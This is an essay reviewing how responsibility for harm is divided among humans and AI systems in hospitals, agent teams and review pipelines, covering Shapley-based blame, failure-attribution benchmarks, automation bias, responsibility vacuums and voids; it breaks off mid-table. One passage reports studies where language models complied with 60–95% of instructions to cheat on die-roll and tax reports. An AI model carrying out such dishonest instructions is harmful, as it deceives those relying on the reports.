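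Mu and Najib prove that the shares add up to the avoidable part of the risk, that participants who contribute equally get equal shares, and that a participant who contributes nothing gets nothing. They are wrong to state that a participant's share cannot fall when the outcome is described more broadly, provided the broader outcome is avoidable. If two operators each have a button and both press, each operator's share of the outcome "both press" is 0.5. "The second operator presses" is a broader outcome, since it occurs whenever both press, but the first operator's share of it is zero. The same example refutes their two claims about adding up shares across outcomes. Zero is the sensible answer, as the first operator has no influence on the second button, but it means that an investigator has to define the harm exactly before assigning shares.

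The method does not account for knowledge or duty. The first car's share would still be 0.64 if snow had covered its sensors and kept it from detecting the other car. It would also be 0.64 if the first car had the right of way, though a court would then probably put most of the responsibility on the second car. Mu and Najib say they are not trying to formalise moral responsibility.

### Fairness properties that conflict

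The Shapley value is one of several possible methods, and Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2021), in *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, compare it with others. They consider a team that makes a series of decisions and does worse than it could have, and they ask how to divide blame for the shortfall. They would like a method to have four properties:

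- Efficiency: the blame adds up to the whole shortfall.
- Symmetry: members who contribute equally to the shortfall get equal blame.
- Invariance: members who contribute nothing to it get none.
- Performance monotonicity: nobody gets more blame for acting in a way that leads to an equal or better result, given what the others do.

They prove that no method has all four. To see why, suppose ten patients have clots. A physician who relies on the recommender would save all ten with a good one, but saves six with the hospital's flawed one. A physician who ignores the recommender saves six whether it is good or flawed. So four patients who could have lived die, whichever physician is on duty.

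The physician who relies on the recommender could not have saved anyone else by acting differently, whether the recommender was good or flawed. Invariance therefore gives this physician no blame, and efficiency gives all of it to the recommender. When the other physician is on duty, neither the physician nor the recommender could save anyone by changing alone, but they could save four patients by changing together. Symmetry and efficiency therefore assign each of them the blame for two deaths. But the two physicians save the same number of patients, so performance monotonicity requires that they get the same blame, which contradicts the assignment of no deaths to one and two to the other.

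The Shapley value has the first three properties, so it lacks performance monotonicity. If relying on the flawed recommender saved only five patients, a physician would do better to ignore it, but ignoring it would raise the physician's blame from half a death to two. Triantafyllou and colleagues found the same effect in a simulation in which one agent could override another's moves but was penalized for doing so. The overseer did not get the least blame when it understood the other agent correctly and responded to it as well as possible. A hospital that used Shapley values to judge its physicians could discourage them from working around a bad system.

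Each alternative has its own drawbacks. One could blame each member for whatever that member alone could have improved, which is a quantified but-for test. This method satisfies performance monotonicity. But in a simulation with four agents, it assigned no blame when at least two agents had to change to improve the result, and it assigned more total blame than the shortfall when any one agent could have fixed it. The Banzhaf index, which resembles the Shapley value but weights all groups equally, can also assign too much blame in total.

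Triantafyllou and colleagues propose a method, average participation, that never assigns too much blame in total and satisfies a weaker form of performance monotonicity. It achieves this by leaving some of the blame unassigned. In the example of the physician who ignores the recommender, it would assign two-thirds of a death each to the physician and the recommender, and leave most of the four deaths unassigned. This is a serious defect to someone who thinks every harm must be assigned to somebody, but less of one to someone who thinks blaming a person too much is worse than blaming them too little.

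The same choice arises when the evidence is incomplete. Triantafyllou and colleagues define a further property, Blackstone consistency, named after the jurist William Blackstone's view that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. Under a method with this property, uncertainty about how the members behaved never increases anyone's blame. A method can achieve this by assigning each member the lowest blame compatible with the evidence, which leaves more blame unassigned when the records are worse.

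### Finding the faulty step in a log

Engineers face this problem when a group of AI agents fails at a task and they want to know what to fix. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduces Who&When, a benchmark that tests whether a language model can work this out. It contains 184 annotated failures from 127 systems of language-model agents that worked together, for example by searching the web and reading files to answer a question. An algorithm assembled most of these systems, each for a single question. One was a mature, hand-designed system with logs of up to 130 steps.

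Zhang and colleagues define a decisive error as a step that, if corrected, would have turned the failure into a success. If there are several, they choose the earliest. This rule is reasonable for debugging but questionable for assigning responsibility. In the hospital case, the decisive error would always be the model's ranking rather than the physician's acceptance, even if the physician had ample opportunity to stop the error.

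Three experts spent about 84 hours labelling the logs and were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels, which they settled by discussion. Language models, mainly GPT-4o, then searched the logs for the error in three ways: all at once, one step at a time, or by repeatedly choosing which half contained it. The best method for naming the responsible agent was right 53.5% of the time, and the best for naming the exact step was right 14.2% of the time. On the longest logs, accuracy in finding the step fell to almost zero. Over many logs, though, all three methods correctly identified the agent that most often made the decisive error in the hand-designed system. An engineer can use that result to decide what to repair, but it does not establish what went wrong in a particular harmed person's case.

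Results had improved considerably by late 2026. *FALAT* (2026) describes a method that searches the log by tracing dependencies between steps. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, simply asked newer models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5. The table gives the best percentage in each category, so the figures in a row may come from different models or methods.

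| | Agent, algorithm-built teams | Step, algorithm-built teams | Agent, hand-designed system | Step, hand-designed system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 29.1 | 19.1 | 12.0 | 4.2 |
| Zhang and colleagues, GPT-4o | 54.3 | 25.5 | 55.2 | 8.8 |
| *FALAT* | 68.0 | 46.0 | 73.0 | 29.1 |
| Zheng and colleagues, direct prompting | 66.7 | 52.4 | 82.1 | 39.3 |

*Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports 72.3% accuracy in identifying the agent and 50.0% in identifying the step across both kinds of system, using a model that judges each log after irrelevant details are filtered out. Judging by their percentages, Zheng and colleagues seem to have tested only about 28 logs from the hand-designed system, so each log changes the score by over three points. Even so, the best models now usually identify the right agent, and find the exact step in a long log about 40% of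 the time.

Some of the remaining errors may be legitimate differences of judgment about which step was at fault. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that three experts who independently labeled 289 logs disagreed about the faulty step in up to about 60% of cases. One expert might think an agent should have searched the web first, for instance, while another might think it fine to start by writing code. A model that agrees with one expert is then wrong by the other's standard. The paper concludes that benchmarks with a single correct answer understate what models can do. The disagreement also makes responsibility harder to assign, because which step caused the failure depends partly on what the agents should have done, and that can't be determined from the log alone.

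Other benchmarks avoid this disagreement by inserting a known error into a run, but that can make the test too easy. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) examined 311 such runs of an agent that plays a text game. In 310 of them, the agent's written reasoning stopped right after the inserted error, so a program could find the error without reading the text. Models trained on these runs scored almost 100%, against 58.8% for GPT-4.1. When Xu and Gao added plausible reasoning after the error, the trained models' scores fell by 31 to 99 points. An investigator who relied on such a model would get confident answers even though it had not learned to trace a failure to its cause.

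### Rerunning the decision

Even a perfect reading of a log reveals only what happened. In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) point out that a label based on a finished log cannot distinguish a cause of the failure from something that merely occurred alongside it. They want researchers to restore the system to its state partway through the run, change only the suspected cause, and let the run continue.

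Restoring the state is difficult. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a simulated environment whose tools failed at random, then continued the run from identical copies of each state. When tools failed 20% of the time, the copies departed from the original run in 20 of the 24 cases but always agreed with one another. An investigator who compared only the copies would have wrongly concluded that the replay was faithful. The saved files had omitted the system's position in its sequence of random numbers, and once the researchers saved that too, every replay matched. An exact replay may be impossible for AI models that run on another company's servers. If so, an investigator has to run each version many times and compare failure rates.

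In a mixed decision system, the human's part of the process cannot be rerun. The hospital could restore its diagnostic model to its state before the first ranking, but it could not restore the physician, who now knows that the patient died. It could show the case to other physicians and count how many accept the antibiotic. The hospital would then learn how physicians tend to respond, which is useful evidence about the system's design but weaker evidence about this physician.

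### Explicit provenance

*Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) argues that developers should build the evidence for attribution into AI agents from the start. Provenance here means a documented history of how an outcome came about. For each step, the system would record the state of its environment and every model output, tool call and message. A separate list would link each component to the party that developed, deployed or maintained it. The record would also cover what each party knew or should reasonably have known, so that nobody could escape responsibility by keeping poor documentation.

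A party's causal contribution is the probability of the harm given what happened, minus the probability if that party's decisions had been removed or neutralised. The party's responsibility weight is proportional to this contribution if it could reasonably have foreseen the harm, and zero otherwise. Any responsibility not assigned to the parties is residual institutional responsibility, which falls on the bodies in charge of matters such as standards, certification, monitoring and compensation.

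With the invented hospital numbers, the diagnostic model's contribution is 60 percentage points, because the risk would have been 10% instead of 70% if it had ranked correctly. The recommender's contribution is 30 points and the physician's is 48. Suppose two different companies developed the AI systems and could have foreseen the harm, but the physician could not. The companies' weights must then be in a two-to-one ratio, but they could be 0.6 and 0.3, with 0.1 left for institutions, or two-thirds and one-third, with nothing left. Hu and colleagues' definitions allow either, so they do not determine how much responsibility institutions bear.

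The measure of contribution is also a but-for test, so it fails in the same cases. In the welfare office, removing either model's flag alone changes nothing, so each developer's contribution is zero. All the responsibility then passes to institutions, even if the developers could easily have foreseen the mistake. Hu and colleagues require that system complexity not erase a real and foreseeable contribution, but their rule covers only contributions above zero. The Shapley value would assign each flag half of the contribution.

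The remainder also cannot always be assigned to anyone. Institutions bear it only if they had the authority and capacity to close the gap and failed to do so. If a certifier did everything it could, the weights still add up to one on paper, but part of the total cannot be assigned to anyone. This is the same problem as in the case of the careful hospital, where the unassigned part had a different name.

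Hu and colleagues tested a different part of the proposal by training monitors to predict, from the steps so far, whether an agent was about to fail. The monitors did much better than chance on four benchmarks. Such predictions could help someone intervene in time, but they do not measure anyone's share of responsibility. In one illustration, a monitor flags a badly chosen search query, and the researchers attribute it to the search tool's developer for not setting limits on what the tool retrieves. The log contains the query, but the researchers added the claim that the developer should have set limits.

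*Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (Solozobov, 2026) sets out what a record of a single decision should contain, including the data available, the model version, the thresholds applied, any human override, and timestamps protected against tampering. Solozobov judges that a system that follows fixed rules can supply five of the record's six parts almost automatically, while a system of AI agents cannot fully supply any of them, because its decisions and evidence are scattered across components that may belong to different companies.

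A good record of this kind can prove what each participant received, what it passed on and when. That is sometimes enough to clear someone, such as a second physician whose name is on the patient's file but who never saw the recommendation. It reveals much less about the person who approved the recommendation. Solozobov acknowledges that a record alone cannot distinguish a human override based on real judgement from a mere formality. The same is true of an acceptance. A physician who accepted the antibiotic four seconds after it appeared on the screen probably did not look at the scan, but a delay of four minutes would not prove that the physician did.

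## Foreseeability and control: what the human reviewer could know and change

A log can prove that a physician accepted an antibiotic the AI recommended. How much blame the physician deserves also depends on whether they could have known it was the wrong drug and whether they had a realistic chance to choose differently.

### Foreseeing a kind of harm

People rarely foresee an accident in detail, so courts in negligence cases usually ask only whether the defendant could have foreseen harm of that kind. In the Scottish case Hughes v Lord Advocate (1963), Post Office workers had left a manhole unattended with paraffin lamps around it. An eight-year-old boy knocked a lamp into the hole, and the resulting explosion burned him severely. Nobody could have expected an explosion, but the House of Lords held the Post Office liable because a child playing with a lamp might well burn himself.

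The result depends on how broadly a court describes the harm. In Doughty v Turner (1964), a cover slipped into a vat of molten liquid, which erupted shortly afterwards and burned a worker. The Court of Appeal rejected his claim because the employer could have foreseen a splash but not an eruption. If the court had described the harm as a burn from hot liquid, he would probably have won.

The same problem arises for a physician who reviews AI output. Everyone knows that a model can be wrong, so every error is foreseeable if described that broadly, but hardly anyone could foresee that accepting this antibiotic recommendation would push this patient's clot down the list. A more useful description is that the model tends to miss clots in patients whose symptoms resemble pneumonia. Whether the physician could know this depends mostly on what the developer and the hospital had found out and passed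 on. Tibebu and Shemtaga's foreseeability bound uses a probability instead of the kind of harm, but somebody still has to specify which outcome the probability is for.

Knowing what kind of harm to expect also helps the hospital more than the physician. If the model misses one clot in fifty, the hospital can require a second scan for patients with certain symptoms. The physician knows that the model will miss some patients' clots, but not which patients', and must either check every patient or trust the model.

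### Blame for an earlier choice

A driver with epilepsy who injures a cyclist during a seizure is responsible because of the earlier decision to drive. Philosophers call this tracing. It also applies to people whose earlier choice left them unable to know what they needed to know.

Suppose a physician switched off a diagnostic model's low-confidence warnings in January because they kept interrupting the work. In June the model recommends an antibiotic, but its confidence about whether the patient has a clot is low. No warning appears, and the physician accepts the recommendation. Nothing on the screen in June would have alerted even a careful physician, but this physician could have foreseen in January that switching off the warnings would lead to such mistakes.

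The philosopher Manuel Vargas objected in 2005 to tracing responsibility back to an earlier choice, because people often could not have foreseen what that choice would lead to. His objection applies to a common way of losing vigilance. A physician opens every scan in the first month, finds that the model is nearly always right, and gradually stops looking. It is hard to identify when this physician chose to become inattentive. It is easier to identify when the hospital decided how many cases to put in a shift and whether the scan would open automatically. The hospital could also have read beforehand about how people behave around reliable machines. Tracing therefore often leads from the person who approved the output to the people who set up the review process.

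### Meaningful human control

The United Nations' disarmament research institute and other organisations have called for "meaningful human control" of autonomous weapons, but interpretations of the phrase conflict. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and Van den Hoven (2018) propose two conditions for such control, adapted from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility. They intend the conditions to apply to civilian systems such as self-driving cars as well.

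The *tracking* condition requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts in its environment. The *tracing* condition requires every outcome to be traceable to at least one human in the chain of design and operation. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) adds that this person must have understood the system's behaviour and been able to influence it. Designers must ensure in advance that such a person exists, whereas tracing in the ordinary philosophical sense begins after the harm.

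Neither condition requires a human to approve each decision. A lift's emergency brake can satisfy both without a supervisor, because it responds to the lift falling and its engineers understand how it works. The hospital's loop could fail both even though a physician approves every decision. The physician may have accepted the first antibiotic because it was safe to try while waiting for more results. The diagnostic model still counts the acceptance as evidence for pneumonia, so it does not respond to the physician's reason. If nobody at the hospital or the developer understood that this could happen, the system fails the tracing condition too.

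### Measuring the human's share

System designers may also want to know how much difference the reviewer makes. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, measure this with entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty in information theory. Entropy is zero when a choice is certain in advance and one bit when it is between two equally likely options.

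Let Y be the AI system's recommendation and X the human's decision, and suppose that the human always has the last word. The human's share of causal responsibility is then

H(X|Y) / H(X)

where H(X) is the uncertainty about the decision, and H(X|Y) is the uncertainty that remains for someone who already knows the recommendation. Douer and Meyer attribute the remainder to the human.

Suppose the treatment recommender proposes an antibiotic for 500 patients and another scan for 500 more. The physician makes every final decision and follows the recommendation for 495 patients in each group. Before seeing the recommendation, an observer has one bit of uncertainty about the decision. Afterwards, the observer can predict it with 99% confidence, which leaves about 0.08 bits of uncertainty (−0.99 log₂ 0.99 − 0.01 log₂ 0.01). The physician's share is therefore about 8%, even though the physician authorised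 all 1,000 decisions. The table repeats the calculation for other override rates.

| Recommendations overridden | Physician's share |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0% |
| 1% | 8% |
| 5% | 29% |
| 10% | 47% |
| 50% | 100% |

Douer and Meyer apply the measure to a weapon that classifies objects as targets or non-targets, with an operator who also has separate information. They assume that the operator is perfectly rational and knows how good the system is. If the system is more than twice as good as the operator at telling targets from non-targets, the operator's share falls below 20%, and if it is more than three times as good, the share is close to zero. When the two are equally good, the share is 40–60% if both are accurate and 60–80% if both are poor, since a poor system gives the operator little useful information. The share is the same whether the operator has to authorise each attack or can only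 stop it, because the same information reaches the decision either way. Douer and Meyer conclude that demands to keep a human in the loop can be futile, which matters for rules such as the EU's duty of human oversight.

The operator's values also matter, because an operator who dreads hitting civilians much more than the designers did will follow even a better system less often. In one calculation where the system was three times as good as the operator, a large difference in values raised the operator's share from under 10% to 40–50%.

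People in the laboratory behaved roughly as the model predicts. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019) reports two experiments in which participants classified items with the help of systems of varying quality. The predicted shares of responsibility correlated strongly with participants' actual influence on the decisions and with how responsible they felt. The exception was participants who were bad at the task but had an excellent system. They relied on it too little, and so influenced the decisions more than was good for the results.

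The measure has serious weaknesses as a basis for blame. A physician who opens every scan and finds every recommendation correct has a share of zero, the same as one who never looks. A physician who decides by tossing a coin has a share of 100%. The measure is also an average over many decisions, so it cannot settle who was responsible for the decision that killed a patient. It also handles feedback loops badly. In the hospital, the model's second ranking partly reflects the physician's first acceptance, but the calculation would count that influence as the model's. A low share is still a useful warning. If physicians almost never depart from the recommendations, the hospital should find out whether they are checking and agreeing or not checking.

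### When decisions arrive faster than people can check them

Some reviewers do not check because they cannot. Romanchuk and Bondar (2026), in *The Responsibility Vacuum*, published in January, describe companies where AI agents write software and a human has to approve each change. They say a *responsibility vacuum* exists when a decision takes effect and nobody had both the authority to make it and the capacity to understand it. (The vacuum is distinct from a responsibility void, which can arise even if every participant understands the decision perfectly.)

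G is the number of decisions that need approval per hour, and H is the number that a person can properly check per hour. Suppose a proper check of a software change takes twelve minutes, so H is 5. If the agents produce four changes an hour, the reviewer can understand each one and answer for it. If they produce sixty, the reviewer has one minute for each, and the company would need twelve reviewers to check them all properly.

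Romanchuk and Bondar allow for a reviewer hurrying a little by setting the breaking point at τ × H, where τ depends on the reviewer and the task. If the reviewer needs at least four minutes to understand a change, the limit is fifteen changes an hour, so τ is 3 when H is 5. Beyond that limit, they argue, the reviewer stops judging changes and approves whatever has passed the automated tests. The approval looks the same in the log either way. After a failure, the reviewer points to the tests, but the tests depended on the agent's report that it had finished, and nobody in the chain understood the change.

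The argument rests on five assumptions:

- The agents' output can grow beyond any fixed human capacity to check it.
- A human must formally approve the changes.
- Approval is needed for each change, and nobody owns a whole batch.
- The organisation rewards speed more than careful checking.
- Authority attaches to individual decisions, not to the batch or the system.

The conclusion is hard to avoid given these assumptions, but companies can change most of them. The claim that checking collapses at the limit also depends on the fourth assumption. A reviewer facing sixty changes an hour could check five properly and hold back the rest, if the company tolerated the delay. If the reviewer chose the five at random and recorded how many were faulty, the company would learn how often its agents make mistakes, which it needs to know to foresee the kind of harm they cause. The sample would not show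 whether a particular change was safe. Romanchuk and Bondar offer a structural argument with schematic examples, but no data on where the limit lies for real reviewers.

Romanchuk and Bondar also argue that adding more automated tests makes things worse, because busy reviewers look at the test results instead of the code. But tests can also save time. If good tests cut a proper check from twelve minutes to three, H rises from 5 to 20 changes an hour. Romanchuk and Bondar reply that this only raises the limit, and that the agents' output can always grow past it. That is true if output keeps growing, but a company that makes fifteen changes an hour is within the new limit and may never need to make more.

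Something similar seems to have happened at the American health insurer Cigna. According to Stanford Law School's *AI and the Accountability Lag*, Cigna reportedly had a system that let its physicians deny claims in batches, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or 3,000 claims an hour. The physicians had authority over every claim but can hardly have understood any of them. Whoever designed the batches, however, could easily have foreseen that wrongful denials would get through. So even when nobody can be held responsible at the level of a single decision, responsibility can be traced to whoever set the pace.

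Romanchuk and Bondar leave companies three options. A company can slow the agents to the speed of its reviewers and give up much of the benefit of automation. It can make one person responsible for a batch of decisions or a whole system, and that person accepts the risk that some decisions will be wrong. Or it can let the system act without individual approval and treat the results as the organisation's liability. They say the last option formally acknowledges the responsibility vacuum without filling it, but is still better than an approval that misleads everyone about who has checked the decision. In their view, training the reviewers or improving the agents would not solve the problem.

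### How often reviewers catch errors

A reviewer who has enough time can still fail to check a system's output properly because of automation bias, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines as the tendency to rely too much on automated output while discounting information that contradicts it. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) describes a precise way to measure this bias, which is to record people's judgements before they see the advice and then count how often wrong advice overturns a correct judgement.

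In an experiment recounted in the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, Dratsch and colleagues found that radiologists rated mammograms much less accurately when the suggested ratings they saw were wrong. The 27 radiologists each rated 50 mammograms and believed the suggestions came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong, compared with 82.3% and 45.5% for very experienced radiologists. The researchers had made up the suggestions, so a real product might be wrong less often or in more obvious ways.

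Training in AI use does not remove the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course that covered evaluating AI output. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o. About 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. For half the physicians, the researchers had put serious errors into three of the six recommendations. This group averaged 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9% for the others, and the gap was 14 points after statistical adjustment. The average includes three cases with sound advice, so the loss on the flawed cases was probably larger.

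A later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested a remedy on 72 physicians with AI training. All could consult ChatGPT-5.1, whose advice again contained errors in three of six cases. Half also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a traffic light based on ratings from three other language models. This half scored 7.6 points higher than the others, with a wide uncertainty range (1.4 to 13.9 points). The result is some evidence against Romanchuk and Bondar's pessimism about automated signals, at least when reviewers have time to act on them. Explanations from the AI system itself are less dependable. The review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that they do not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations. It also reports that people defer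 more when an output is harder to check.

Outside the laboratory, people often ignore AI recommendations. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in the courts, describes a trial in which judges followed a risk tool's recommendations 70% of the time, and several other studies that found frequent overrides. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a trial with real patients, researchers could not tell from physicians' notes which physicians had received the chatbot's assessment. The physicians evidently did not copy it wholesale, though their notes would also look alike if the chatbot mostly wrote what they would have written anyway. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) observes that most controlled studies of oversight use artificial checking tasks, so nobody knows precisely how many errors reviewers catch at work.

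This evidence makes missed errors foreseeable for the hospital, so it cannot treat the physician's approval as a reliable safeguard without testing it, for instance by occasionally inserting a known error. The physician's position is less clear. On Thompson's argument, it is no excuse that most colleagues would have made the same mistake, but this does suggest that the task was harder than it looks to people who already know the answer.

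### Leaving the method to the machine

Someone who gives an AI system a goal may prefer not to know how the system will reach it. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) studied this in 13 experiments in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*. In the first, 597 people rolled a die ten times and earned more money for higher reported rolls. About 95% of those who reported the rolls themselves were honest. Among those who had a machine report for them, about 75% were honest when they had to tell it exactly what to report for each roll, about 50% when they chose the data that trained it, and about 15% when they only set a dial somewhere between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit". A second experiment, in which 801 people could choose whether to delegate, gave almost the same results.

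People could turn the dial towards profit without writing an instruction to report a two as a six. But a machine that reports die rolls can raise profits only by misreporting them, so anyone who thought about it could foresee cheating, even without knowing which rolls the machine would change. That would be enough under the test that courts use for negligence, and a vague instruction would be no defence.

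Köbis and colleagues had people write instructions in ordinary language for either a human or an AI agent. In a die-roll task they found no evidence that people asked machines to cheat more, and in a similar task about paying tax the difference was small. But human agents complied with about 25% to 40% of the instructions to cheat fully, although refusing cost them money, while language models complied with about 60% to 95%. These figures are a poor guide to current systems, because the models, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now old, and adding an explicit ban to the user's instructions greatly reduced the cheating. When an assistant does refuse, the person in charge can no longer plausibly say that they did not realise what they had asked for.

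### The moral crumple zone

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that a human operator can absorb the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The operator then protects the system and the reputation of those who built and managed it. This can easily happen in a responsibility vacuum, because somebody's name is still on the approval.

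Elish's main example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. No instrument showed the water level directly, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Newspapers blamed human error. Elish agrees that the operators made the accident worse, but points out that others had designed the misleading control room and managers had ignored trouble with clogged filters for weeks. She gives a similar account of the crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009, and applies the same argument to self-driving cars, including the Uber car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona.

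Two accidents cannot show how common the pattern is, but experiments on blame provide a partial test. An early study, *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2018), described cars with a main driver and a second driver who could intervene. Either could be a human or a machine, and in every story the car killed a pedestrian. When only the second driver made a mistake, by swerving into the pedestrian, people blamed a machine about as much as a human. When the main driver failed to avoid the pedestrian and the second failed to intervene, people blamed the machine less than the human. The machine's blame also depended on its partner. For the same behavior as main driver, it averaged 68 points out of 100 when the second driver was a machine and 57 when the second was human. The effect disappeared in a further study where the car had to hit either one pedestrian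 or five.

This supports Elish's account for accidents in which both human and machine err, but more recent results fit it less well. Liu and Li (2026), in *AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution*, had 300 young adults read about a legal recommendation that turned out to be wrong. On a seven-point scale, the human reviewer's responsibility averaged 5.56 when the AI system only searched for documents, 4.44 when it drafted a recommendation that the reviewer could revise, and 3.87 when the reviewer did little more than check for procedural errors. Across the same scenarios, the AI system's rating rose from 1.99 to 4.76. The scenarios differed in several ways, so it is unclear which difference mattered most. But participants did not put all the blame on the reviewer, and they blamed the AI system more when the reviewer had little to do.

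The readers of these stories knew exactly what the reviewer could do, whereas newspaper readers in 1979 did not know that the operators' instruments were misleading. This may explain why the results differ from Elish's cases. If people assign blame according to how much control they think an operator had, a crumple zone will form mainly where the operator seems to have had more control than they did. In an experiment in the United States, Japan and Germany, *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions* found that participants held humans responsible for harm that AI systems caused under those humans' supervision. People can also blame the machine, and Joo (2024), in *It's the AI's fault, not mine*, found that they do so more when they think it has a mind.

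Operators may misjudge their own control as well. In *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026), 274 people supervised a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies. An AI system let them choose from six, four, two or one of the possible actions, or reject them all. People with only one action felt less responsible for a crash than the rest, but those with two felt about as responsible as those with six. In the last emergency, every action led to a crash. Those with a choice may have felt more responsible partly because they had made more mistakes earlier, but none of them could have saved the drone that time. Faas and colleagues warn that designers may be tempted to offer such pseudo-choices, which would leave operators feeling responsible for outcomes they could not change.

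## Completeness: group decisions for which no one is responsible

A group can make a bad decision for which no member is responsible, even when none of them has the excuse of too little time or information. Philosophers call this a responsibility void. It results from how a procedure divides power among the participants, so it can arise without AI. It differs from the problem of many hands because everyone may know exactly who did what. A void violates completeness because the shares of responsibility for an outcome cannot add up to one if nobody has a share.

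### The could-have-prevented rule

Researchers who study voids mathematically usually start from a principle that the philosopher Harry Frankfurt stated and criticised in 1969, that a person is morally responsible for an action only if they could have done otherwise. Frankfurt thought that someone who acts willingly can be to blame even if a hidden onlooker would otherwise have forced them to do the same thing. The researchers turn the principle into an exact rule that a participant is responsible for an outcome if, at some point, they had a strategy that would have prevented it whatever the others did. The rule ignores intentions and carelessness.

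Shi (2023), in *Responsibility in Extensive Form Games*, applies the rule to clemency in Montana, where a prisoner who had lost every appeal could ask to be released. Under the law in 2014, a board considered the request first. If the board refused, the request failed. If it supported the request, the governor made the final decision.

Suppose the prisoner is innocent. If the board supports the request and the governor refuses, the governor is responsible, because the governor could have released the prisoner. If the board refuses, nobody is responsible. The governor had no say, and the board could not have guaranteed a release, because the governor might have refused anyway. In *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms*, Jiang and Naumov (2025) consider a version in which the prisoner is executed and point out that letting the governor go first would not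 help, because nobody would then be responsible whenever the governor refused.

Most people would say the board is responsible for its refusal. The NESS test also counts the refusal as a cause, since the refusal and the law together were enough to keep the prisoner in jail. A rival rule gives the same answer by holding responsible whoever removed the last chance of a different outcome. If the outcome is avoidable at the start and participants act one at a time, exactly one of them removes that last chance, so the rule leaves no voids.

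Shi objects that removing the last chance is not enough for responsibility. A doctor who neglects a dangerously ill patient for six days and cures them on the seventh removes the last chance of death but deserves little credit, because the patient could have died on any of the first six days. Shi therefore also requires that the participant could guarantee the outcome from the beginning and never lost that ability. With two participants, someone is always responsible under this narrower rule or the could-have-prevented rule.

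With three participants, both rules can fail. In December 2014, Montana's legislature received a bill to let the governor grant clemency without the board's support. Its main purpose was to help Barry Beach, who was serving 100 years for a murder he may not have committed. If the legislature had rejected the bill and the board had then refused clemency, nobody would have been responsible under either rule. The board could not have guaranteed from the beginning that Beach would stay in prison, because the legislature could have taken away the board's power. But the House of Representatives approved the bill in January 2015, and the governor granted Beach clemency that November.

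### Elected dictatorships

*Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making* (Naumov and Tao, 2025) proves that a procedure has no voids under the could-have-prevented rule exactly when it is an elected dictatorship. The proof assumes that there are two possible outcomes, such as treating a patient or not, and that participants know everything that has happened so far. A participant is a dictator at a given step if they can secure either outcome from there, whatever the others do. A procedure is an elected dictatorship if, on every path it can take, somebody is a dictator at some step. Different people can be dictators on different paths, and the procedure need not include an election.

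In one example, a university dean can decide a question alone or pass it to a three-member committee that votes by paper ballot. No committee member can guarantee a result, so none of them is ever responsible. The dean could have secured either result at the start, and so is responsible for whatever the committee decides.

The procedure for launching American Minuteman missiles has no dictator. The President must give the order, and two officers must then turn their keys at the same moment. If the missiles are launched, all three people are responsible, because each could have prevented it. But if the country is under attack and the President decides not to retaliate, nobody is responsible for the missiles staying in their silos, because nobody could have guaranteed a launch.

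Half of the proof shows that a dictator is responsible for the actual outcome, because the dictator could have secured the alternative.

For the other half, suppose that a procedure has no voids but one of its paths has no dictator. Somebody is responsible for the outcome of that path, so at some step somebody could secure one of the two outcomes. Take the first step where this is true, and suppose that Ann can secure Yes there. She is not a dictator, so she cannot also secure No. Suppose she makes a move that keeps Yes secure. That move must lead to at least one position from which she still cannot secure No, since otherwise the move would have been a way to secure No. The others may act so that the group reaches that position. If the same happens at every later step, the outcome is Yes, and Ann could never have secured No.

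Nobody else could have secured No after that first step either, because two people cannot both be able to guarantee opposite outcomes. Since the procedure has no voids, somebody must be responsible for this Yes, so that person must have been able to secure No at an earlier step. But nobody could secure anything at an earlier step. This is a contradiction, so the path must have had a dictator.

### A physician and an AI system

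Suppose a hospital gives a treatment only if an AI system approves it and then a physician does too. The physician can refuse a treatment the AI system has approved, but cannot overrule the AI system if it blocks one. This is the clemency procedure with the AI system in place of the board.

Now suppose the hospital changes the procedure so that the AI system only makes a recommendation, and the physician is free to treat the patient or not. The table lists who is responsible for the outcome under each procedure.

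| What happens | Both must approve | Physician decides freely |
|---|---|---|
| AI objects, patient goes untreated | Nobody | Physician |
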